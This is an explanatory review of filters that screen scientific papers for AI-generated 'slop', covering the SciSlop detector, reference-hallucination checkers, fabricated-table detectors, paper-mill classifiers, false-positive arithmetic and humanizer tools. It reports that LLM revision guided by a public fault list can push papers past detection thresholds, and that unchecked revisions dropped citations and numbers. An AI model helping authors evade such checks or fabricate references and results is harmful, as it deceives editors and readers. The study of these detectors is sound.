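- Plain prompt: they asked for a better paper, with clearer organisation and argument.
- Claude Code: they made the same request through Anthropic's coding agent, which can search and edit the paper's files.
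- AI review: another LLM reviewed the paper in each round, and Claude revised it in response.
- Slop list: Claude received definitions of the faults, their locations in the paper and advice on repairing them.
- SciSlopHarness: Claude received a similar list, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each change with the original manuscript, the experiment results and the code. It reversed any change that they didn't support.

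The team then measured how far the average revised paper was from the average human-written one on each of the six measures, and added up the six distances. The last column of the table shows those distances with SciSlop's weighting applied. These values are approximate because some measures don't apply to every paper.

| Version of the AI-generated papers | Total distance from the human averages | Combined score relative to the human average |
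|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.78 | +0.30 |
| Plain prompt | 1.68 | +0.28 |
| AI review | 1.48 | +0.25 |
| Claude Code | 1.40 | +0.23 |
| Slop list | 2.31 | −0.11 |
| SciSlopHarness | 0.52 | +0.09 |

Compared with the original papers, SciSlopHarness removed 71 percent of the distance, while Claude Code, the best of the other four approaches, removed 22 percent. SciSlopHarness therefore left 63 percent less distance than Claude Code. Part of its lead comes from erasing text from diagrams, which the other approaches couldn't do.

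The slop list produced the largest total distance because Claude cut repeated text, unused sections and isolated citations to well below the human averages, although the instructions contained no target score. The list also led to the cluttered conclusion about Delta-Prefill Switching and the invented physics question. In another paper, Claude removed a sentence repeated from the abstract along with four citations to earlier work, while SciSlopHarness reworded the sentence and kept all four citations.

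When Oh and colleagues removed the step in SciSlopHarness that checks changes against the records, the revised papers came closer to the human averages, but 23 percent of the revision rounds broke a rule, such as the requirement to keep every cited work and reported number. No round broke a rule under the full procedure. A score close to the human average is therefore poor evidence that a revision has improved a paper. Having reviewers rate the revised papers would have been a better test, but the team did not do this.

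Oh and colleagues count a score below the human average as a failure, but such a score would help an author get past a filter, which flags only high scores. After revision with the slop list, the average AI-generated paper would look less sloppy than the average human-written one. This holds, by a small margin, even if the doubtful figure for repeated text is left out of the gain and set equal to the human average.

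The definitions and repair advice are public, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model. An author could therefore use the slop list approach without knowing much about the research. Some of the resulting damage, such as lost citations, would be hard for an editor to notice without the earlier draft.

An editor could also flag papers that score far below the human average, but an author could evade this by making only half of the suggested changes. SciSlop is more likely to work on papers whose authors haven't tried to evade it, or as a checklist for authors before they submit.

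### Is it detecting AI, weak papers or something else?

The benchmark compares human-written papers that leading venues accepted with AI-generated papers that are mostly much weaker. FARS papers received an average rating of 3.17 across 282 reviews, with none above 6, the mark for acceptance on the ICLR scale. Tang and colleagues recruited the reviewers themselves, which could have favored their system, but the ratings were still low. Agents4Science accepted only 48 of its 247 papers in the benchmark. A perfect judge of quality could therefore get most of the pairs right without being able to detect AI authorship.

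The benchmark would need weak human-written papers and strong AI-generated ones to separate the two explanations. The ICLR test supplies the weak human-written papers, but no equivalent test uses strong AI-generated ones. Such a test is possible because FARS papers have human ratings and Agents4Science papers have decisions, but Oh and colleagues don't report whether the better AI-generated papers had lower slop scores.

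Reviews of FARS papers suggest that slop is only a small part of what was wrong with them. Tang and colleagues found that 93 percent of reviews criticised the experiments or evaluation, most often for testing the idea too narrowly, while only 20 percent criticised the writing or presentation. SciSlop doesn't measure whether a method was tested on enough datasets, so it can miss this problem in a paper whose sections connect well.

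Differences in file format could also have affected the result. The team read every human-written paper from its original LaTeX code but had to rebuild the structure of 229 Agents4Science papers from PDFs. If the software missed a cross-reference, the AI-generated paper would score higher even though the reference was there. The team checked the conversion on 18 papers available in both formats and recovered a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the originals. Heading counts are weak evidence that the software also recovered cross-references, on which the best measure depends. Converting the human-written papers from PDFs too would have made the comparison fairer.

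The FARS papers avoid this problem because the team had LaTeX code for both papers in each pair. But FARS drafts papers section by section, and Tang and colleagues set it up to write short, focused ones. Missing links between sections could result from that procedure, in which case a system that wrote or revised the paper as a whole might link them better. The published detection results combine FARS and Agents4Science, so they don't show whether cross-section references are equally useful for detection on both.

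The Agents4Science papers are only loosely "AI-generated". Authors had to estimate AI's contribution to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing, and only 23.3 percent of submissions reported at least 95 percent AI work at all four stages (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). In about 43 percent, humans did most of the work in at least one stage. Some of these papers could be closer to AI-assisted, and a human who planned the argument may have prevented some of the breaks that SciSlop looks for.

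The number of AI systems is harder to judge. FARS is a single system, but Agents4Science authors used many models. Bianchi and colleagues found that 62.5 percent of the accepted papers used OpenAI's GPT models, a third used Gemini and a third used Claude, with some using more than one. These models date from 2025, and papers written with newer ones may have different faults.

Other research systems also produce papers that differ considerably in length and use of figures. *ScientistOne* (2026) compared 75 papers from five systems and found average lengths from about 2,600 to 5,400 words. The papers by Sakana's system had no figures, so SciSlop's figure measure could not apply to them.

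Of the 390 AI-generated papers, 321 (82 percent) are in computer and data science. Fields have different conventions for diagrams, results tables and cross-references, so a human-written history or medical paper might score high just because it follows its own field's conventions. A journal outside computer science would need to test SciSlop on its own accepted papers before choosing a threshold.

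There is also no separate test set of AI-generated papers. Oh and colleagues settled the details of the measures on SciSlopBench before applying them to ICLR. They decided in advance whether a high or low value of each score would count as AI-like and gave the groups equal weight, which limits how closely they could have fitted the detector to the benchmark. But choices such as the list of linking expressions or the cutoff for repeated text may still work better on these 390 pairs than on new ones.

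Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test new AI systems and more disciplines. They also say the scores concern a paper's reasoning and don't establish an author's intent or misconduct. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a reply to the paper or an independent test of SciSlop.

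## Can a filter check the evidence instead of the writing?

SciSlop checks how a paper's parts connect, but not whether its contents are real. Other filters look for invented or recycled content by checking each reference against bibliographic databases, analysing the numbers in result tables, or searching for text that resembles paper mill output.

### Looking up every reference

An LLM writes by predicting plausible words, so it can combine a real researcher, a likely title and a suitable journal into an article that doesn't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 LLMs across 40 research fields and found that between 14 and 95 percent of the citations they produced were hallucinated.

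A reference checker works in four steps:

1. It extracts the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, year, venue and, if there is one, DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. It searches databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the title or DOI.
3. It compares the closest record with the entry, allowing for small differences in spelling.
4. It labels the entry as verified, mismatched or not found.

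A citation checker can flag real references as fabricated if it extracts them incorrectly. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracted an earlier finding that 939 citations in 50 survey papers were phantoms. None were fabricated. One cause of the error was a search pattern that copied extra text onto the end of valid DOIs. In a second audit, İlter used the papers' LaTeX code and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Nine of the 13 kept a real work's subject but had invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine.

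The databases are also incomplete, and authors don't always cite a work under its original title. ICLR (2026) reported a "significant false positive rate" for the checker it ran on submissions, which flagged cited works when authors had translated their non-English titles. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 were problematic, including some with wrong authors or DOIs and others to works nobody could find.

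| Checker | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change. But every checker flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, and an editor would have to look up each of those by hand.

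Searching more databases can increase false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested LLMs as reference checkers, without database searches and with up to five per reference. With searches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent of the bad references, but it also wrongly flagged about 43 percent of the sound ones, up from about 13 percent without searches. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although each database lacks many real papers.

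A better rule is to flag a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict. Kim and colleagues built a two-stage checker that passes only uncertain cases to an LLM. It caught 99 percent of bad references, with a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent. They treat these results as a best case because they developed the first stage alongside the test.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a hallucinated reference. If an author cites a real paper but names the wrong conference, some checkers count the entry as a hallucination and others as an ordinary mistake. Kim and colleagues found that changing this definition changed which checker ranked first. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts an entry as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong.

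### How many references are invented?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated references. The team, which includes arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles.

The team looked only for titles that don't exist:

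1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent.
2. An LLM removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54 percent.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some references were unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0 percent of references were unmatched before and 1.4 percent are now, the estimate is 0.4 percent. Like the word counts for LLM use, this method estimates the total for a collection but doesn't identify individual fakes.

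| Archive, August 2025 | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Almost two-thirds of the August total came from journal articles. The data end that month, so the team estimated the annual figure by assuming the trend continued through December.

LLMs are the most likely cause of the increase. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and arXiv subfields with more signs of LLM writing had more hallucinated references, although the correlation was only moderate (0.44). Papers with fake references also tend to have only a few. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

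Existing checks removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions.

Fake references are common enough to matter, but so rare that a checker can flag more real references than fake ones. At arXiv's rate, about four in 1,000 references are fake. The two-stage checker by Kim and colleagues would probably catch all four, but it would also flag about 37 real references, so roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, shows how much checking this leaves for people. It began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed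 30 as hallucinated, though its criteria were deliberately strict.

A separate audit of PubMed Central found far fewer fakes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues attribute twice that number to August 2025 alone. The numbers probably differ largely because Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number. That left out about 28 million others, and an invented reference may have neither identifier. The 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum, while the larger estimate depends on the normal error rate having stayed the same. Both studies found a steep rise. In Topaz's audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to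 one in 277 in early 2026.

Conference papers have the same problem. In December 2025, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 (*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*). Their checker, which GPTZero sells, flagged 90, and people confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the fakes. One submission with an average rating of 8 cited a real paper but listed ten people who hadn't written it. But only four of the 50 averaged 6 or higher, so reviewers had given most of these papers low ratings without noticing the fake references. GPTZero doesn't explain how it chose the 300, so the rate for the whole conference may not be one in six.

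Estimates for published conference papers depend heavily on the checker. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 percent. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly 5 percent of papers from the same conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent conference. ACL, which runs one of the three, found over 100 more among the papers it had accepted for 2026.

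### Tables with invented numbers

A fabricated paper may cite only real work, but it still needs results. In March 2026, Huang, Peng and Qu released a benchmark of fabricated result tables in *TAB-AUDIT*. They gave GPT-4o the abstracts of related papers on language processing and had it write complete papers, including results for experiments that nobody had run. The main set contains 976 of these fabricated papers and 1,012 recent human-written papers from arXiv. Three doctoral students who judged 50 of the tables did only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.66.

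The detector relies on a difference between a table's words and its numbers. An LLM has seen many tables and can easily produce suitable headings, row labels and names of measures. The numbers are harder to imitate because in a real study they come from measurement. The program therefore makes one copy of the table with the numbers masked and another with only the digits, and a small language model calculates the perplexity of each. The mismatch is

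*f* = sign(*z*) × log(1 + |*z*|), where *z* = PPL(digits) − PPL(words)

Suppose the words in two tables both have a perplexity of 12, while the digits have a perplexity of 13 in the first table and 19 in the second. Then *z* is 1 for the first table and 7 for the second, and *f* is 0.69 and 2.08. The higher value makes the second table more suspicious, since its numbers are unusual for such an ordinary layout. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating.

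Other features describe the table's shape and patterns in its numbers. Fabricated tables tended to be tidier than human-written ones, with more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell steadily and less variety in decimal places. In human-written tables, one number was more often the difference or percentage change between two others. The program takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses these medians to score the paper.

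| Fabricated papers written by | AUROC | Caught at a threshold set for 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, also used for training | 0.987 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2, new to the detector | 0.883 | 21.8% |

The drop in AUROC would be serious for an editor, even though it looks modest. The detector misses about one fabricated paper in 15 on familiar data and almost four in five on the new data. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so the detector would need regular retraining on fabricated papers from each new model, which editors would first have to obtain.

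The benchmark also can't show whether the detector recognises fabrication or just AI authorship, because all its AI-generated papers have invented results. A fairer test would include AI-generated papers with real experiments, such as those by FARS. A researcher who invents one table in an otherwise honest paper also has a good chance of escaping detection, because a single odd table barely changes the median.

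Some older checks look for impossible numbers. Huang, Peng and Qu mention the GRIM test, which applies to averages of whole numbers. If 20 people rate something from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right. The test needs no training data and works regardless of who wrote the paper, but it can't catch a fabricated average that is mathematically possible, such as 3.45.

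### Text that resembles a paper mill's

Tortured phrases, such as "fake neural organization" for "artificial neural network", often arise when paper mills run published text through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks. In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov describe how their website searches for these phrases. They began with 276 phrases. By February 2025, the list had grown to 6,545, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

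The search runs daily. Volunteers read the papers it finds, add any new phrases to the list, and post their assessments on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) calls the phrases "tips" that direct attention to suspect papers. Reading is the slow step, and 1,344 of the 2,088 suspected papers on an early list had not yet been assessed.

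Volunteers are needed because a phrase can have an innocent explanation. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it. "Civil war" and "internal war" are both genuine terms, but researchers extending the list to the humanities at first thought one was a tortured version of the other.

A trained classifier can find patterns that nobody has listed. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, applied one to 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 (9.9 percent) as potential paper mill publications. The rise that Lagidze reported comes from this study. The classifier processes only the title and abstract, so it checks the writing and not the data.

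Scancar and colleagues assembled 2,202 retracted cancer papers listed as paper mill products in the Retraction Watch database, and an equal number of papers they presumed to be genuine. They used most of these to train and tune BERT, a language model that classifies text, and kept the rest for testing. BERT scores each sentence, and the program uses the average score to decide whether to flag the paper. They also tested it on papers in which image specialists had found manipulation.

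| Test | Paper-mill papers caught | Presumed genuine papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4%) |
| Image specialists' papers | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (1%) |

Scancar and colleagues calculate that if one in ten cancer papers came from a paper mill, about 30 percent of the flags would be false at the 4 percent error rate. At a 1 percent error rate, less than 10 percent would be false. If only 3 percent of papers came from mills, a common estimate for biomedicine as a whole, about 60 percent of the flags would be false at the 4 percent error rate.

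The 4 percent may be too low for ordinary papers. The presumed genuine papers came mainly from Nordic institutions, highly cited Taiwanese work and four leading journals. Only 101 of those used to develop the classifier came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 were from the four journals. Yet the classifier flagged 36 percent of all Chinese cancer papers. Of the mill papers it missed, 90 percent were Chinese, which Scancar and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't simply flag Chinese authors. But most of the known mill papers seem to have been Chinese, so most of the misses would be too. A better test would use ordinary Chinese papers that specialists had checked by hand.

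Some independent evidence supports the flags. The classifier flagged 72 percent of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or misidentified cell lines, although it had no access to those findings. Three journals now use it on submissions, and none rejects a paper because of a flag alone. A flag means that the title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers, possibly because a mill copied the flagged paper.

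### What does a hit prove?

A reference that neither databases nor a human search can find is close to proof of carelessness, because an author can't have read a work that doesn't exist. It doesn't prove that an LLM wrote the paper, since the author may have copied the fake from someone else's list. In the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5 percent of 94 researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them. The editor can ask the author for a copy of the work, and if it does exist, the author can settle the matter by sending one.

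People disagree about how much one fake reference reveals about the rest of a paper. ACL holds that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document", and arXiv bans authors for a year over hallucinated references. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks what anyone can conclude about the rest of such a paper, and reads a NeurIPS board statement as a sign that its leaders don't know what to do.

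Hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, so fake references do tend to accompany other problems. But most affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two fake references, which could come from a researcher who did real experiments and let a chatbot complete the bibliography. A fake reference is a good reason to read the rest of the paper more sceptically, but it doesn't show that the experiments are invented.

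Once someone has ruled out a quotation or a genuine term, a tortured phrase is strong evidence that software reworded the text. A high score from the table detector or the cancer classifier is much weaker evidence. It means that a paper resembles others that were fabricated or retracted, but the editor can't point to a sentence or number that is wrong, and the author has nothing specific to answer. Such a score is a reason to request the data or find a specialist reviewer, but it would be unfair to reject a paper for the score alone.

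All these filters can miss a well-made fake. Russinovich and colleagues checked references for about 4 cents per paper, and their tool is free to download, so a dishonest author can run it and replace any invented references it finds before submitting. Some invented references may also become harder to detect as more papers cite them. Google Scholar already lists works that exist only as citations in other papers, and Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title as real if several papers cite it.

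A real reference can also be misleading, since the cited paper may not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than invented titles, and a database search can't detect it because someone has to read both papers. To fake results, a fabricator could have an LLM write a short simulation that produces noisy measurements around a plausible average. The numbers in the table would then be consistent with one another and pass the GRIM test, and they might well get past the table detector.

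## What happens when a filter is wrong?

A detector that wrongly flags only 5 percent of sound papers can still be wrong about four in ten of the papers it flags. The share of submissions that are slop, called the base rate, is usually low, so even a small error rate among sound papers produces many wrong flags.

### How many flagged papers are sound?

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 1,000 are slop. Its detector catches 65 percent of the slop and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other papers.

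1. Of the 1,000 slop papers, it flags 650.
2. Of the 9,000 sound papers, it flags 450.
3. It therefore flags 1,100 papers in total, and 450 / 1,100 is 41 percent.

If the journal treats each flag as an accusation, it wrongly accuses 41 percent of the flagged authors. That figure assumes the filter catches 65 percent of slop, about what SciSlop's best single measure achieved at this false-positive rate. SciSlop's combined score caught only 27 percent. With that score, the journal would have 270 correct flags and the same 450 wrong ones, so 62.5 percent of the flagged authors would be innocent.

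In general, if *b* is the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × FPR / [*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR]

| Base rate | Slop caught | Sound papers flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 5% | 650 | 450 | 41% |
| 10% | 27% | 5% | 270 | 450 | 62.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.0041% | 650 | 0.37 | 0.06% |
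| 1% | 65% | 5% | 65 | 495 | 88% |
| 50% | 65% | 5% | 3,250 | 250 | 7% |

The last two rows use the same detector as the first. Since nobody has counted how many submissions are slop, a journal can't know which row applies to it.

At the false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent that the company reports for Pangram 4, the journal would wrongly flag about one in 27,000 submissions. That rate comes from English web pages, and the narrow margin of error given in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, 0.0032 to 0.0050 percent, applies only to similar texts. For the previous version, Masrour and colleagues reported rates of 0.49 percent for poetry and 0.17 percent for academic writing that had been through Google Translate. At 0.17 percent, the journal would wrongly flag about 15 of its 9,000 sound papers, but that rate is uncertain because it comes from a single flag in a sample of 600 texts.

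The 0.0041 percent figure also measures how often the detector labelled human-written texts as AI. The share of sound papers that a journal would reject by mistake is a different figure, and it may be much higher if their authors used an LLM to edit them.

### Who bears the errors?

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that false positives and false negatives harm different people. A wrongly flagged author has to contest the verdict and may lose the paper's place in the journal. If the detector misses a manuscript written largely by an LLM, reviewers and editors spend time on it in the belief that the text reflects its authors' thinking.

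NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas to make her prose look more human.

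A researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal, but the same detector will probably give the text about the same score there. If many journals use that detector, it will probably repeat its mistake at each one.

Flagged authors also have little to respond to. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage and its source, but an AI detector typically returns a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) argues that nobody can check such a verdict against evidence. It also mentions reports, so far only anecdotal, that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

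### Are detectors biased against non-native English writers?

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven early AI detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly classed an average of 61 percent of the 91 TOEFL essays as AI-generated, a figure reported in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

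Vocabulary probably explains the difference. People who know fewer English words use common ones more often, and common words are easy for a language model to predict. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors got wrong were more predictable (had lower perplexity) than the rest. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When they had it simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more. ChatGPT had edited both sets, so the detectors were responding to the range of vocabulary rather than to AI involvement.

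Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, flagged none of the same 91 essays. That is a large improvement, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent. The essays have also been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues warn that companies can easily train on public benchmarks. Pangram argues that the bias shrinks once the training data include enough non-native writing. Turnitin, another detection company, responded to the 2023 finding by reporting that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than 300 words, which would include many abstracts.

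Free detectors can still be very bad. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 texts by non-native writers, about half of them academic. They had each text in its original form and as a native-speaking editor at Wordvice, an editing company, had corrected it. One of the three researchers works there. They ran 13 freely available detectors, and these are some of the false-positive rates on texts from before ChatGPT:

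| Detector | Original text | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made some detectors more likely to flag the text as AI-generated and others less likely. A researcher who pays for professional editing therefore can't know whether it will raise or lower the risk of being flagged.

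The most extreme false-positive rates are partly due to the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, though a careful user would set a separate threshold for each detector. They tested no texts by native speakers, so the study measures errors on non-native writing but not whether detectors are biased against it. They also tested no AI-generated texts, so a detector that flags almost nothing would look excellent. When Nakajima and Mizuno set thresholds to flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts, Binoculars and three other free detectors missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts that LLMs had rewritten.

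Results can be worse in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, and a widely downloaded one flagged 81.4 percent of human-written passages. Its AUROC was 0.29, so it usually rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. The bias reported in 2023 is no longer a fair criticism of every detector, but it is still a good reason for a journal to test a free detector on its own authors' writing before installing it.

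### When the detector is right about the wording

Detectors can't distinguish text polished by an LLM from text generated by one, Andrew Gray told 王. A filter can therefore flag authors who did the research themselves and used an LLM only to improve their English. Researchers who write in a second language are the most exposed, because they often use LLMs to translate and polish their work. Modern detectors may no longer mistake these researchers' own English for LLM output, but they can correctly detect that an LLM helped with the text.

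*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* shows that a flag is a poor measure of how much an LLM helped. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the abstracts that the LLM had written from the article alone, and 64 percent of the older abstracts that the LLM had edited. The prompt for these edits went beyond grammar and asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Correcting a few verbs would presumably trigger fewer flags.

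Suppose that at the journal with 10,000 submissions, an LLM wrote the abstracts of all 1,000 slop papers and edited the abstracts of 3,000 of the 9,000 sound ones. At these rates, the detector would flag 970 slop papers and 1,920 sound papers, even if it flagged none of the other 6,000. About two-thirds of the flagged papers would be sound, even though an LLM had written or edited every flagged abstract.

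The effect also differs between fields. Among published abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 2.1 percent in chemistry and 26.6 percent in theology. GPTZero flagged fewer, but its share was also higher in theology. These may not be false positives, because nobody knows which authors used an LLM. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–2015 in either field, so heavier use of LLMs for editing seems a more likely cause than theologians' usual style. A publisher that rejected every paper Pangram flagged would still turn away more than ten times as large a share of theologians as of chemists, without learning anything about the quality of their work.

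In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth considers Pangram a decent tool for studying trends across many texts but objects to using it against individuals. The objection is weaker if the accusation is only that an LLM worded a passage, since the best detectors seldom flag English prose that a person wrote, but much stronger if the accusation is that the author did no real work, because the score isn't evidence of that.

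### New models and changing human prose

A detector's error rates can also change after an editor has bought it. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 LLM versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* before 2019. They trained detectors on rewrites by some versions and tested them on rewrites by others, always with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of human-written abstracts.

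| Detector trained on | Tested on rewrites by | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | Median of all 23 versions | 99.9% |
| Earlier OpenAI models | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier Meta models | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Any of three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-4 | At most 0.2% |

The decline was abrupt. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught at least 85 percent of the output from each of 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study. The two failures, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, were the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessor's. An editor could therefore learn more about whether a detector still works by comparing a new model's word frequencies with those of older models than by checking when the detector was last updated. The comparison needs only a sample of the new model's rewrites.

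Running a separate detector for every model is a poor solution. Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written abstracts. They didn't all flag the same ones, so together they flagged 11.9 percent. At the journal with 9,000 sound papers, that would be about 1,070 wrong flags, more than the number of slop papers it received. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8 percent of human-written abstracts, but it missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

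Commercial detectors can also become less reliable as new models come out. In the same study, Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5 percent for GPT-5 to 79.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that shortly after GPT-5.4 came out, an earlier version of Pangram passed 66 percent of that model's abstracts as human. Pangram did much better after an update in May. It has since retired version 3.3.2, and the successor may catch more. In both studies the detector almost never mistook human-written abstracts for AI text, so its failures on new models burdened reviewers rather than innocent authors.

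TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key* reports a warning that as authors absorb LLM phrases into their own prose, detectors trained on older writing may wrongly flag them. How often this happens is hard to measure. Researchers usually measure false positives on texts from before ChatGPT, because they can be confident a person wrote those. A rate measured on abstracts from 2010 may therefore be too low for abstracts from 2026. A fair test would require scientists to write new abstracts under observation.

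### Are rewriting tools dishonest?

Humanizers can weaken the signals that prose detectors use. *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹* (李, July 2026) describes the argument over a new humanizer designed for research papers and grant applications.

Opinions differ on humanizers, tools that make AI-written text sound more natural. Miguel Angel Blazquez Rodriguez, a plant biologist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, called using one cheating. Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, supports such tools. Many scientists whose first language isn't English already use AI to polish their writing, and Teplitskiy thinks that making the result sound more natural further reduces their disadvantage. Michael Lauer, who for years oversaw the US National Institutes of Health's grants to outside researchers, considers using a humanizer to evade detection very serious misconduct.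 He thinks the attempt to hide something is worse than the original violation.

The tool's developer, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota named Ding, distinguishes the tool from how people use it. Ding agrees that failing to disclose AI help is misconduct where a journal requires disclosure, whichever program produced the text. After the criticism, Ding changed the tool's description to say that it improves clarity and tone, rather than that it removes traces of AI, and added a note that authors must still disclose AI use.

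Teplitskiy and Lauer are mostly talking about different authors. If a researcher has disclosed the AI help, rewriting the text again is just more editing, but a researcher who conceals it to pass a check is deceiving the journal, even if the research is good. But disclosure doesn't protect an honest author from an editor who rejects papers by AI-detection score. *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* (Giray, 2026) lists arbitrary limits on the percentage of AI text among the reasons people turn to humanizers, so a strict limit can encourage the concealment it is supposed to prevent.

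### Which safeguards help?

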